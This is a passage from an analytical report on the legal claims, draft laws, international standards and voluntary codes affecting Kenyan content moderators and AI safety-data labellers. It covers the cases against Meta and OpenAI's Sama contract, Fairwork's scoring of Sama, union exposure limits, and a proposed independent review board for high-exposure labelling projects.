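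The workers want the court to cancel the confidentiality agreement and find that both companies violated their rights. The headline of the article reporting their claim puts their demand at 3.6 billion shillings, but 100 million for each of 30 people makes 3 billion. The companies' denials in the same article concern an earlier case brought by moderators, in which the companies said that professionals looked after the staff's mental health.

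### From moderators to safety labellers

Foxglove suggested in 2023 that the reasoning about Facebook could also apply to OpenAI. Part of it could, because OpenAI supplied the passages, defined the categories and used the labels. The work therefore belonged to OpenAI in much the same sense that moderation belonged to Meta. The two jobs can also be equally distressing, although there is less evidence of harm from text.

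It would be harder to show that OpenAI controlled the labellers' working day than that Meta controlled its moderators'. Facebook's moderators logged in to Meta's own system, and one of them, Mahlet Yilma, told the court that she had to review 500 to 1,000 items a day and spend no more than 60 seconds on each. She also said that Meta controlled training, staffing levels and pay. OpenAI sent batches of text to Sama and says it set no productivity targets. Its project lasted about four months, whereas Sama moderated for Facebook for four years. A judge could reasonably conclude that Meta was an employer of the moderators but that OpenAI was a customer of Sama.

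Platform workers would have an even harder case. Courts usually consider how closely a company controls and supervises a worker, and how much the worker depends on it. SCL's *Below the Filter* points out that Meta's clear moderation policies helped show control in Kenya, but that control is harder to prove when software allocates the work and customers rate it. A Remotasks worker might have to prove first that she was an employee, and then that the lab was her employer.

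The arguments for jurisdiction over Meta are easier to apply to OpenAI. Mutemi argued that Meta does business in Kenya because it has millions of users there, earns money from them and pays the country's digital services tax. OpenAI had not released ChatGPT in 2021, so this argument would be weaker for the labellers on its Sama contracts than for anyone labelling for it today. She also argued that the violations took place in Kenya, and that argument would apply equally to a labeller in Nairobi.

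A separate lawsuit, in which two Ethiopians and a Kenyan institute accuse Meta of amplifying hate speech during the war in Tigray, may also help. Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, explains that the High Court accepted jurisdiction because Facebook had a content review centre in Nairobi when the petition was filed. Sama ran that centre. By the same reasoning, an outsourced labelling team might be enough to bring a client lab before a Kenyan court, although a temporary project is a weaker connection than a permanent regional centre.

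Labellers could also sue for negligence, which would not require them to prove that the lab employed them. In Vedanta v Lungowe, a 2019 case about pollution from a Zambian copper mine, the UK Supreme Court let villagers take the mine's British parent company to trial. It held that a parent may owe a duty of care if it takes over, supervises or advises on the dangerous activity. Kenyan judges can consider English decisions but do not have to follow them. The comparison is also imperfect because a client lab is a customer, not a parent company. But negligence is a more natural argument for labellers than claiming the lab employed them, because the lab chose the dangerous material even if it never set their shifts.

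### Kenya's bill to protect clients

Kenya's Parliament could settle the question before the judges do. The Business Laws (Amendment) Bill would make an outsourcing firm responsible for claims by its own staff, and so protect the client. In December 2024 President William Ruto told a public meeting that Kenya had already changed the law so that nobody could take outsourcing companies to court again over such matters, but the bill was still before the Senate.

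The government's reason is jobs. Computer Weekly attributes Nairobi's success as an outsourcing centre to high unemployment and a young, increasingly educated and largely English-speaking workforce. Foreign clients can find similar workers in Uganda, India or the Philippines. If Kenya is the only place where a client risks a lawsuit from its supplier's staff, some clients will probably avoid it. Losing one client can put many people out of work, as when Sama made 1,108 workers redundant after Meta left. Gathimba argues that the government's desire for these jobs has effectively put it on Meta's side.

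The bill is a poor response to a reasonable concern about jobs. A client that can't be sued has less reason to check what its supplier does, and workers with a claim against an insolvent supplier may get nothing. A better law could limit the client's liability to specific duties, such as paying for treatment and unpaid wages when the supplier fails to. Clients could then estimate the cost, and a price increase of a few per cent would be less likely to drive them away than the risk of unlimited damages.

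Meta faces such claims in Spain as well as Kenya. The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026) reports that a small union sued Meta and Telus, the outsourcing firm, over 2,062 redundancies in Barcelona. Telus said it had lost its contract with Meta, and the main unions had accepted a redundancy package. The smaller union calls the layoffs retaliation, because more than half the workers had begun legal action over alleged pay discrimination based on language and origin.

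The bill also probably would not end the pending cases. New laws do not normally apply to past events unless they say so. The moderators also rely on rights in Kenya's constitution, including the right to fair labour practices, which an ordinary act of parliament cannot remove. The bill would mainly affect people who start work after it passes.

Mwananchi's *How cases against technology giants could shape digital jobs in Kenya* notes that Kenya also lacks rules for digital workplaces, a gap Ongaya pointed out in his ruling. He ordered public bodies to review the law on safety in such work and report back, but the Court of Appeal set that order aside with the rest. The Oversight Lab is now calling for investigations of the companies and tighter regulation of the whole outsourcing industry, which is nearly the opposite of what the bill proposes.

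### An international standard for platform work

A national law can drive work to a neighboring country, which is an argument for international rules. The International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency in which governments, employers and unions vote, has been negotiating standards for platform work. In June 2025 its annual conference decided that the standards would be a binding convention with a non-binding recommendation, and left the final text for June 2026.

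The definitions from the 2025 negotiations cover people who work for pay through a digital labour platform, online or at a particular place, whether or not the law classes them as employees. A Kenyan who labels images at home on a platform like Remotasks would therefore qualify, even as an independent contractor. This improves on most labour law, which would first require her to prove that she is an employee.

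The draft platform standard probably would not cover a labeller on Sama's payroll. It defines a digital labour platform as a business that uses automated systems to organise or facilitate work for whoever requests it. Sama used software to set targets, but it was an ordinary employer with offices, shifts and supervisors. Its staff would have to rely on the ILO's general conventions, such as those on workplace safety and the freedom to form a union. The draft also concentrates on the platform's duties, so it would do little to make labs pay for anything when they buy labels through a platform.

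An ILO convention binds only the countries that ratify it, and the United States, where most of the large platforms and labs have their headquarters, rarely does. If Kenya ratified this one, it would have to regulate platforms that may have no office or assets there. The European Union's directive on platform work, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, applies only to work performed inside the EU, so it does not cover workers in Kenya.

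### Due diligence in the European Union

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive (2024) requires large companies to look for serious harm to people and the environment in their own operations and among their business partners, and to prevent it or put it right, regardless of who employs the workers affected. The EU weakened the directive considerably in early 2026, before it had taken effect.

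The amended directive covers European companies with more than 5,000 employees and over €1.5 billion in worldwide revenue, and foreign companies with more than €1.5 billion in revenue inside the EU. The earlier thresholds were 1,000 employees and €450 million. Meta, Google, Microsoft and Amazon still qualify easily. Whether a younger lab qualifies depends on its European sales. Sama would have been far too small to qualify, but the directive would still reach it through its clients.

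A company's "chain of activities" includes partners who help develop its products or services. Labelling text for a chatbot's safety filter seems to fit that description. The chain also includes indirect partners, so a lab could not avoid its duty by putting a subsidiary or a shell company between itself and the labellers. The rights companies must consider include safe working conditions, fair pay and an adequate living wage or, for self-employed workers, an adequate income.

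A client lab would start with a general survey of where harm is most likely and most severe. Reports of trauma among Kenyan labellers would be hard to ignore. The lab would then have to investigate the suppliers involved more closely and take appropriate measures. These could include contract terms on quotas and care, but the directive also expects companies to change their own purchasing practices where necessary. A lab that demanded weekly therapy sessions but refused to pay for them would be unlikely to satisfy the directive. If the lab had caused harm, alone or jointly with its supplier, it would have to provide a remedy.

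Workers and unions could complain to the company or take their concerns to a national regulator, which could fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue. For a company with revenue of $200 billion, roughly that of Meta, the maximum fine would be $6 billion.

Injured workers lost the most in the amendment, which removed the original directive's EU-wide right for victims to sue companies that failed in their duties and left civil liability to each country's law. European courts usually apply Kenyan law to claims for injuries suffered in Kenya, so a labeller who sued in Dublin or Amsterdam might face the same unanswered questions as the moderators in Nairobi. Any fine would go to the state rather than to her. Companies also don't have to comply until July 2029, which is too late to help anyone who worked for Sama.

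France has had a law of this kind since 2017. Its largest companies must publish and carry out a plan to prevent serious abuses by their subsidiaries and regular suppliers, and people harmed by a failure to do so can sue. Teleperformance has its headquarters in Paris, and in 2023 it bought Majorel, the firm that took over Facebook moderation in Nairobi, so its duties extend to Majorel. The French law may be more useful to workers in Nairobi than the European one, although it puts the duty on the outsourcing firm and not on the American client.

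### Using data protection law to obtain evidence

Any of these claims requires documents, which the companies usually hold. One way to seek them is through the right of access in Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which five former moderators used to send requests to Teleperformance and Sama. An organisation has one month to answer such a request, or three in complex cases. It can't simply refer people to an online portal, because a portal may leave out records that a formal request would cover.

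According to Tighanimine and colleagues, no worker had previously sent such a request to a data-work outsourcing firm. Employment contracts and confidentiality agreements count as personal data if they concern an identifiable person, but the companies interpreted this rule in different ways and sent different kinds and amounts of material. The evidence of misleading job titles, short terms and long confidentiality periods came from the contracts they sent.

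The method has a legal weakness. The GDPR generally applies only if an organisation processes the data in connection with an establishment in the EU, offers goods or services to people there, or monitors their behaviour there. This is narrower than the account given by Tighanimine and colleagues, who say it covers any organisation that moves personal data into or out of the EU, wherever the people concerned live. A request has a good basis if a Paris headquarters handles staff records from Nairobi, but the basis would be much weaker if the company had only a Dutch office that dealt with sales. The companies answered without a court ruling, so another firm could still refuse.

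So the smart-glasses workers can't rely only on their claim that the material they labelled was stored on servers in Frankfurt. They would need to show which company controlled the records about *them*, and whether it did so through a European office.

The central dispute in Nairobi is who ran the work from day to day. Contracts alone also can't show this, but records from the client's own systems might. Meta Platforms Ireland, a European company, is a defendant in the Kenyan cases, and the moderators say Meta's software tracked their screen time and movements. If the Irish company controls those records, a moderator could ask it for her login times, handling times and accuracy scores. Detailed performance records held by Meta would be useful evidence that it managed her work. Safety labellers could send the same request to a lab with a European subsidiary, though a lab that received only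 batches of anonymous labels may have nothing to send them.

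## Voluntary standards and whether companies follow them

Few laws limit how much violent material offshore data workers may see or set out the care they must receive, so much depends on rules that companies adopt voluntarily. An industry body, a university project, a union federation and Germany's development agency have all proposed such rules, and client labs have made their own promises.

### Rules for client labs

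Partnership on AI is a non-profit organisation whose partners include AI companies. Its *Data Enrichment Sourcing Guidelines* (2022) sets five rules for teams that order data work. The teams must pay at least the local living wage, run a pilot first, choose suitable workers, test the instructions on some of them, and let workers ask questions and contest rejected work.

The pay rule is the most detailed. For work paid by the task, the team times people in the pilot, including the minutes they spend reading instructions and checking their answers, and then sets the rate:

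pay per task = hourly living wage / tasks completed per hour

Partnership on AI's *AI is powered by data enrichment workers…*, a web page that accompanies the guidelines, advises against basing task rates on the simple median completion time, because slower workers would earn less than the living wage. Suppose the living wage is $1.50 an hour and the median worker needs five minutes per task. A rate based on the median would be 12.5 cents, and someone who needs eight minutes would earn only 94 cents an hour. That worker would need a rate of 20 cents to earn the living wage.

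The guidelines do not cover exposure limits, psychological care, unions or what happens after a project ends. They are better suited to a team commissioning labels for pictures of street scenes than for descriptions of rape.

Staff from both OpenAI and Sama contributed to the white paper behind the guidelines, Partnership on AI's *Responsible Sourcing of Data Enrichment Services* (2021), though not necessarily on their employers' behalf. Late that year, the two companies nevertheless began the project on which Sama's agents took home less than $1.50 an hour.

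Google's research laboratory DeepMind went further and adopted the guidelines across the organisation. *Implementing Responsible Data Enrichment Practices at an AI Developer* (Jindal, 2022) explains that DeepMind's existing ethics committee was unsuitable for projects involving data workers. The committee had an outside chair and followed the procedures of university review boards. Under those procedures, participants' pay can't depend on completing a task successfully, but data workers earn money by completing tasks.

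DeepMind therefore created a second route. Partnership on AI's *Process and Outcomes of the DeepMind and PAI Collaboration* describes a sorting stage that separates studies of research participants from projects that use data workers. A committee with an outside chair reviews the studies, even harmless psychology experiments. Representatives of DeepMind's own teams review the data-worker projects, even when the work involves labeling abuse, so the company that wants the labels also reviews the project.

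DeepMind's researchers told Jindal that the process felt efficient and made them think harder about the workers. According to Partnership on AI's *Reactions, Impact, and Next Steps*, some also worried about the cost and extra time. This feedback came from inside the lab, so it shows that a lab can work within the rules but doesn't show what any worker earned. The Partnership also helped design the process, so its account is not independent.

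### Rules for outsourcing firms

Fairwork's principles apply mainly to the firm that hires the workers. They cover pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. Each principle is worth two points, and a firm can't earn the second without the first. For pay, a firm earns the first point if everyone receives the local minimum wage for all hours worked, and the second if everyone receives a living wage.

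Fairwork's current certification text requires firms to limit exposure to disturbing material, rotate tasks, offer confidential counselling and let workers ask for other tasks without penalty. A firm that can't provide these safeguards must turn the project down. Confidentiality agreements must not stop anyone from reporting safety concerns or seeking support, and clients should tell workers what the work is for where they can foresee it. The text sets no maximum number of hours of exposure.

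In eight protocols published with moderators' unions in June 2025, UNI Global Union proposes that moderators spend no more than one hour a day, and five hours a week, on the most disturbing content, with no quotas for it. They would see therapists independent of the employer, with at least one individual 45-minute session a month, and could keep using psychological support for 24 months after their contracts end. UNI Global Union's *Global content moderators alliance demands Mental Health Protocols in Tech supply chain* (2025), the appeal that launched the protocols, names Meta, Alphabet, TikTok and OpenAI.

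OpenAI paid for about 12,000 hours of work on its Sama project over roughly 17 weeks. If all the text had counted as the worst kind, the limit would have allowed each labeller only 85 hours, and Sama would have needed about 141 people instead of 36. It would also have had to find them other work for the rest of each week. A firm with thousands of staff on ordinary annotation could manage this, but almost four times as many people would have read the abuse.

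The one-hour limit is only a reasonable guess. UNI Global Union justifies it by comparison with the emergency services, but its examples from police work, dispatching and journalism involve rotation, debriefing and counselling, not an hourly limit. The protocols also call for blurred or grey images, which did little to reduce distress in the experiments described earlier. Moderators who labelled images told the union that they had to remove the blur to see enough detail, and that this hurt their performance scores. Two other moderators could switch off the worst content, but then received few tasks or none, and no pay for that time. The demand to abolish quotas for such content therefore seems more important than the demand for blurring.

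GIZ's 2026 report, written by the Aapti Institute in India, proposes that employers class each task as low, medium or high risk and set exposure caps, breaks and rotation for each class. It also proposes extra pay for high-risk work as a fixed multiple shown on the payslip, so that a supervisor can't withhold it. It gives no figures for the caps or the multiples. Employers would hire outside trauma specialists to screen new staff, with their consent, and to see them regularly afterwards. Lead firms would publish how many data workers they use, what those workers do and what risks they face.

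### What client labs have promised

OpenAI described its practices in the GPT-4 system card, published in March 2023, two months after Perrigo's investigation. It promised annotators a market wage and the right to opt out of tasks they found unpleasant. It also mentioned mandatory breaks, blurring and clear project categories for sensitive material, and wellness surveys for workers hired through outsourcing firms. The wage promise is weak, since $1.44 an hour may well have been the market wage in Nairobi.

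Google said in its December 2023 technical report on the first Gemini model that it paid all data workers at least a local living wage, under practices based on the Partnership on AI's white paper. In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic said it would use only platforms committed to fair pay and safe working practices wherever the workers live. Anthropic's minimum of $16 an hour is more specific, and in 2022 it gave red-teamers warnings and a choice of topics. Meta asks its contractors only to pay above the local industry standard and provide on-site support.

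To check such promises, outsiders need to know what workers take home and which firms a lab uses. Amazon, Google and Meta would not disclose this in 2025. Filipino workers reported illegally low pay on Google's self-driving car project, but the Gemini promise concerned a different product, so their reports don't directly contradict it. They do show why a large company's general assurance is weak evidence of how workers are treated on a particular project.

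| | Partnership on AI | Fairwork | UNI Global Union | GIZ | Client labs' statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay floor | Local living wage | Minimum wage for one point, living wage for two | Living wage | Living wage plus hazard pay | Market wage (OpenAI), living wage (Google), $16 an hour (Anthropic), above industry standard (Meta) |
| Exposure limits | None | "Reasonable" limits | One hour a day, five a week | Caps by risk class, no figures | Breaks and opting out (OpenAI) |
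| Psychological care | None | Confidential counselling | Independent therapists | Independent trauma specialists | Wellness surveys (OpenAI), on-site support (Meta) |
| Client and purpose | Neither | Purpose, where foreseeable | Type of material only | Public data on tasks and risks | Type of material (OpenAI) |
| Right to organise | None | Yes, with bargaining for the second point | Yes, with bargaining | Yes, with worker representation in client contracts | None |
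| After the contract | None | Severance after redundancy | 24 months of psychological support | Severance | None |
| Enforcement | The lab checks itself | Public scores and audits | Unions and joint safety committees | Laws, client contracts and independent complaints bodies | The lab checks itself |

### What research ethics would add

No code in the table requires independent approval before anyone sees the material. DeepMind's internal review comes closest, but its reviewers work for the client. Research rules also give injured participants free treatment and compensation for lost wages without proof of fault. No code gives injured workers both once their contracts end. The unions' 24 months of support would help people whose symptoms appear late, but a former moderator with severe PTSD may need specialist care for longer, as well as an income.

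The codes also set no level of illness among workers at which the work must stop, although UNI Global Union wants employers to track workers' health. By contrast, a drug trial with serious risks usually has an independent committee that can end it if too many participants fall ill.

### Sama's scores in 2023 and 2025

To score a firm, Fairwork's researchers collect public information, question managers and interview workers, then compare the evidence with each principle. Outside reviewers score an anonymised summary separately, and all the scorers meet to agree on a provisional result. The firm sees that result and can send more evidence or change its policies before the score becomes final. A missing point means that Fairwork lacked proof of compliance, so it does not by itself prove a violation.

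Sama volunteered to be the subject of Fairwork's first AI report (2023). Muldoon, Cant and colleagues (2023) describe the fieldwork in *The poverty of ethical AI*. In April and May 2023 they visited two Sama centres in Nairobi and one in Gulu, Uganda. They report 46 interviews with workers and managers. Sama arranged most of these in its own meeting rooms, and managers had personally invited some of the workers. To offset this, the researchers also found current and former employees without Sama's help.

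The company advertised a living wage, which it calculated as 27,469 shillings a month for Kenya in 2022. One worker's payslip showed basic pay of 23,805 shillings, about 13% less. Senior managers said most employees might be on yearly contracts, but most workers the researchers met had contracts of one or three months. Several workers said managers had demanded sex in return for jobs, or had left pregnant women without work to avoid paying maternity leave.

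On this evidence Sama scored 0 out of 10. It then made 24 changes or commitments, including higher basic pay, and by December it had 5 points: two for pay, two for conditions and one for contracts.

In 2025 the score fell to 3, with Sama keeping one point in each of those three areas. It lost the point for a living wage. It also lost the point for paid leave and a safety net, because casual workers had neither paid leave nor health insurance. Workers still described bullying and favouritism. Sama had adopted a policy on the freedom to join a union but had not recognised any independent body of workers. One worker said that managers answered requests for higher pay or shorter hours with "You have a choice; you can quit."

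The fall doesn't prove that conditions got worse, because Fairwork gave points partly for promises in 2023 but counted only those that had led to improvements in 2025. Fairwork could not confirm that Sama had kept seven of its 24 promises, and Sama had not made one-year contracts the default, though it had promised to. Muldoon and colleagues had reported in 2023 that workers confirmed the changes in follow-up conversations. Either those conversations missed some gaps or Sama let the changes lapse.

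Sama also gave the researchers less access the second time. Any voluntary scheme has this weakness, because a firm can stop cooperating when it no longer expects a good result. Still, the 2025 assessment produced 22 more changes or commitments. Some were small, such as a 2.3% rise in the lowest Kenyan salary, from 30,120 to 30,805 shillings. By November 2026 Sama was winding down, so even the better changes and commitments may now protect very few people.

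Other assessments can give a different impression. Sama (2025) announced in June that it had renewed its B Corporation certification, which is for companies that meet social and environmental standards, with a score 19.9 points higher than before. It also mentioned renewable electricity and a smaller carbon footprint. A client that relied on the certification could have missed the problems Fairwork found four months later. Sama was not an unusual case, as Fairwork gave Appen's operation in the Philippines 4 out of 10 in 2025.

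Fairwork now offers certification for client labs and suppliers. A company earns the first label, "Onboard", during the initial risk assessment, before it has shown any improvement, so buyers should ignore it. Only the second label, "Endorsed", depends on follow-up audits one or two years later.

### Whether unions get better results

A company can also declare that it already complies. The outsourcing firm Telus told TIME that it believed it met all eight of the moderators' protocols, which include a living wage and the right to organise. In the same article, Berfin Sirin Tunc, who moderates TikTok for Telus in Turkey, said that she earned a little over $4 an hour and that all her colleagues were in debt. UNI Global Union cites press reports that Telus dismissed moderators in Turkey who tried to organise. Telus's stated belief is not evidence that it complies, though the union has its own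 interest in the dispute.

Agreements that workers negotiate are easier to enforce. In 2022, Teleperformance signed a global agreement with UNI Global Union that commits the company not to oppose organising. Its moderators in Colombia have since won a collective agreement, and those in Kenya are still organising under the global agreement. GIZ reports that the Alphabet Workers Union secured at least six weeks' severance and a ban on invasive monitoring for contract workers.

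In Nairobi, Richard Mathenge, who led a team at Sama, helped found the African Content Moderators Union in 2023. He describes the conditions that led to the union in *Data Workers Organizing*, a documentary he made with former colleagues. Kenya's Data Labelers Association is drafting model contracts. Neither group can do much about a client that moves its work to another country.

### Competition and the ethical supplier

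Muldoon and colleagues argue that competition and pressure from investors, as well as bad management, explain Sama's failings. Clients can buy much the same labels from many firms and may move a contract to another country over a small difference in price. Longer contracts and higher wages for workers either raise a supplier's price or cut its profit. Investors want that profit, so the supplier holds down spending on workers while still advertising its ethics, which helps it attract investors and senior staff.

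Sama had raised $14.8 million and then $70 million from investors. Late-stage investors typically want a return of at least 20% a year and hold their shares for about six years, which would roughly triple their money (1.2⁶ ≈ 3). Sama's staff also had little bargaining power, because the company had far more willing workers than jobs. Managers said that at any time there might be 40,000 applicants, 2,000 people who had finished the basic training and 1,000 former workers waiting without pay for a new project.

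In response, Sama's managers called the living wage a "benchmark", said that everyone reached it once bonuses were included, and partly blamed inflation for any shortfall. One manager estimated that Sama paid 10–15% more than similar firms. Employees who had worked at other firms agreed that Sama was among the better employers. In a randomised trial from 2017 to 2020, people who received training and a job with Sama earned 40% more on average than those who did not.

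The trial is good evidence that Sama's jobs raised incomes, but it began while Sama was still a non-profit. A job can also raise someone's income and still pay less than the employer advertises. The reply about bonuses is weaker, because workers who need a bonus to reach a living wage have a strong reason to skip breaks.

The argument about competition is plausible, but evidence from one firm can't establish it. Competition explains short contracts and unpaid waiting, but not why managers would demand sex from applicants. Those demands saved Sama no money, although the long queue of applicants made them easier to make. Two of Sama's later investors, a development fund and a pension fund, also seemed willing to accept lower margins and wait longer for returns. And Sama improved its terms after bad publicity, which Muldoon and colleagues accept works against competitive pressure.

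Their practical conclusion is still sound. They found that Sama offered some of its better conditions because clients had asked for them. OpenAI could easily have afforded to double its labellers' pay, but Sama could not have paid for the raise alone. Standards for suppliers will therefore achieve little unless clients agree to pay the cost of meeting them.

### An independent review board

Client labs could fill the largest gap in the codes by agreeing to submit high-exposure projects to an independent board for approval. These would be projects in which workers are likely to see or write graphic material for more than, say, an hour a day.

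A board of five could include a clinician who treats trauma, two current or former data workers chosen by workers' organisations, and a specialist in filters or red-teaming who could judge how many labels the lab needs. The chair would come from the country where the work takes place and have no ties to the industry. The lab and the outsourcing firm would answer the board's questions but have no vote. American rules for university review boards also require at least five members, including one from outside the institution.

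The board would read real samples of the material, the daily quota, the contract and the plans for care. It could approve the project, refuse it, or demand changes such as a lower quota or a model that removes near-duplicates before people read them. If the lab later changed the material, it would have to return to the board. Under this rule, the board would have examined the OpenAI image pilot before Sama's staff collected any of the 1,400 pictures.

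The board would also pause a project already under way if workers' distress scores rose by more than an agreed amount. An independent clinician would measure distress before workers started and every month afterwards. Workers would need full pay during a pause, because otherwise they would have a strong reason to report that they felt fine.

The cost would be modest for a project of any size. Suppose each member spends ten hours on the first review at $60 an hour, administration costs $1,000, and two shorter reviews later cost $750 each:

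5 × 10 × $60 + $1,000 + 2 × $750 = $5,500

The fee is 3.7% of the $150,000 that OpenAI says it paid Sama, but seven times what OpenAI paid for the image pilot, so small pilots would need a quick check by one or two board members. The monthly health checks would cost extra. Labs may worry more about the delay than the fee, since three weeks is a long time in a four-month project, but the firm could recruit and train staff during the board's review.

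If each lab chose and paid its own board, the board would have a reason to approve that lab's projects. Labs should therefore pay into a common fund, which would assign board members to projects in turn. The board's power would come from contracts in which labs promise to send no material without its approval. A lab could still leave the scheme or take a refused project elsewhere, but publishing each refusal, with the type of material but not the product, would at least make either move embarrassing.

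Board members would often have to decide on weak evidence, particularly about text, and would struggle to detect harm that builds up over several projects unless workers brought their exposure records with them. Refusing a project would also take work away from people, so the board should normally try a lower quota first and ask the labellers after a month whether it was low enough.
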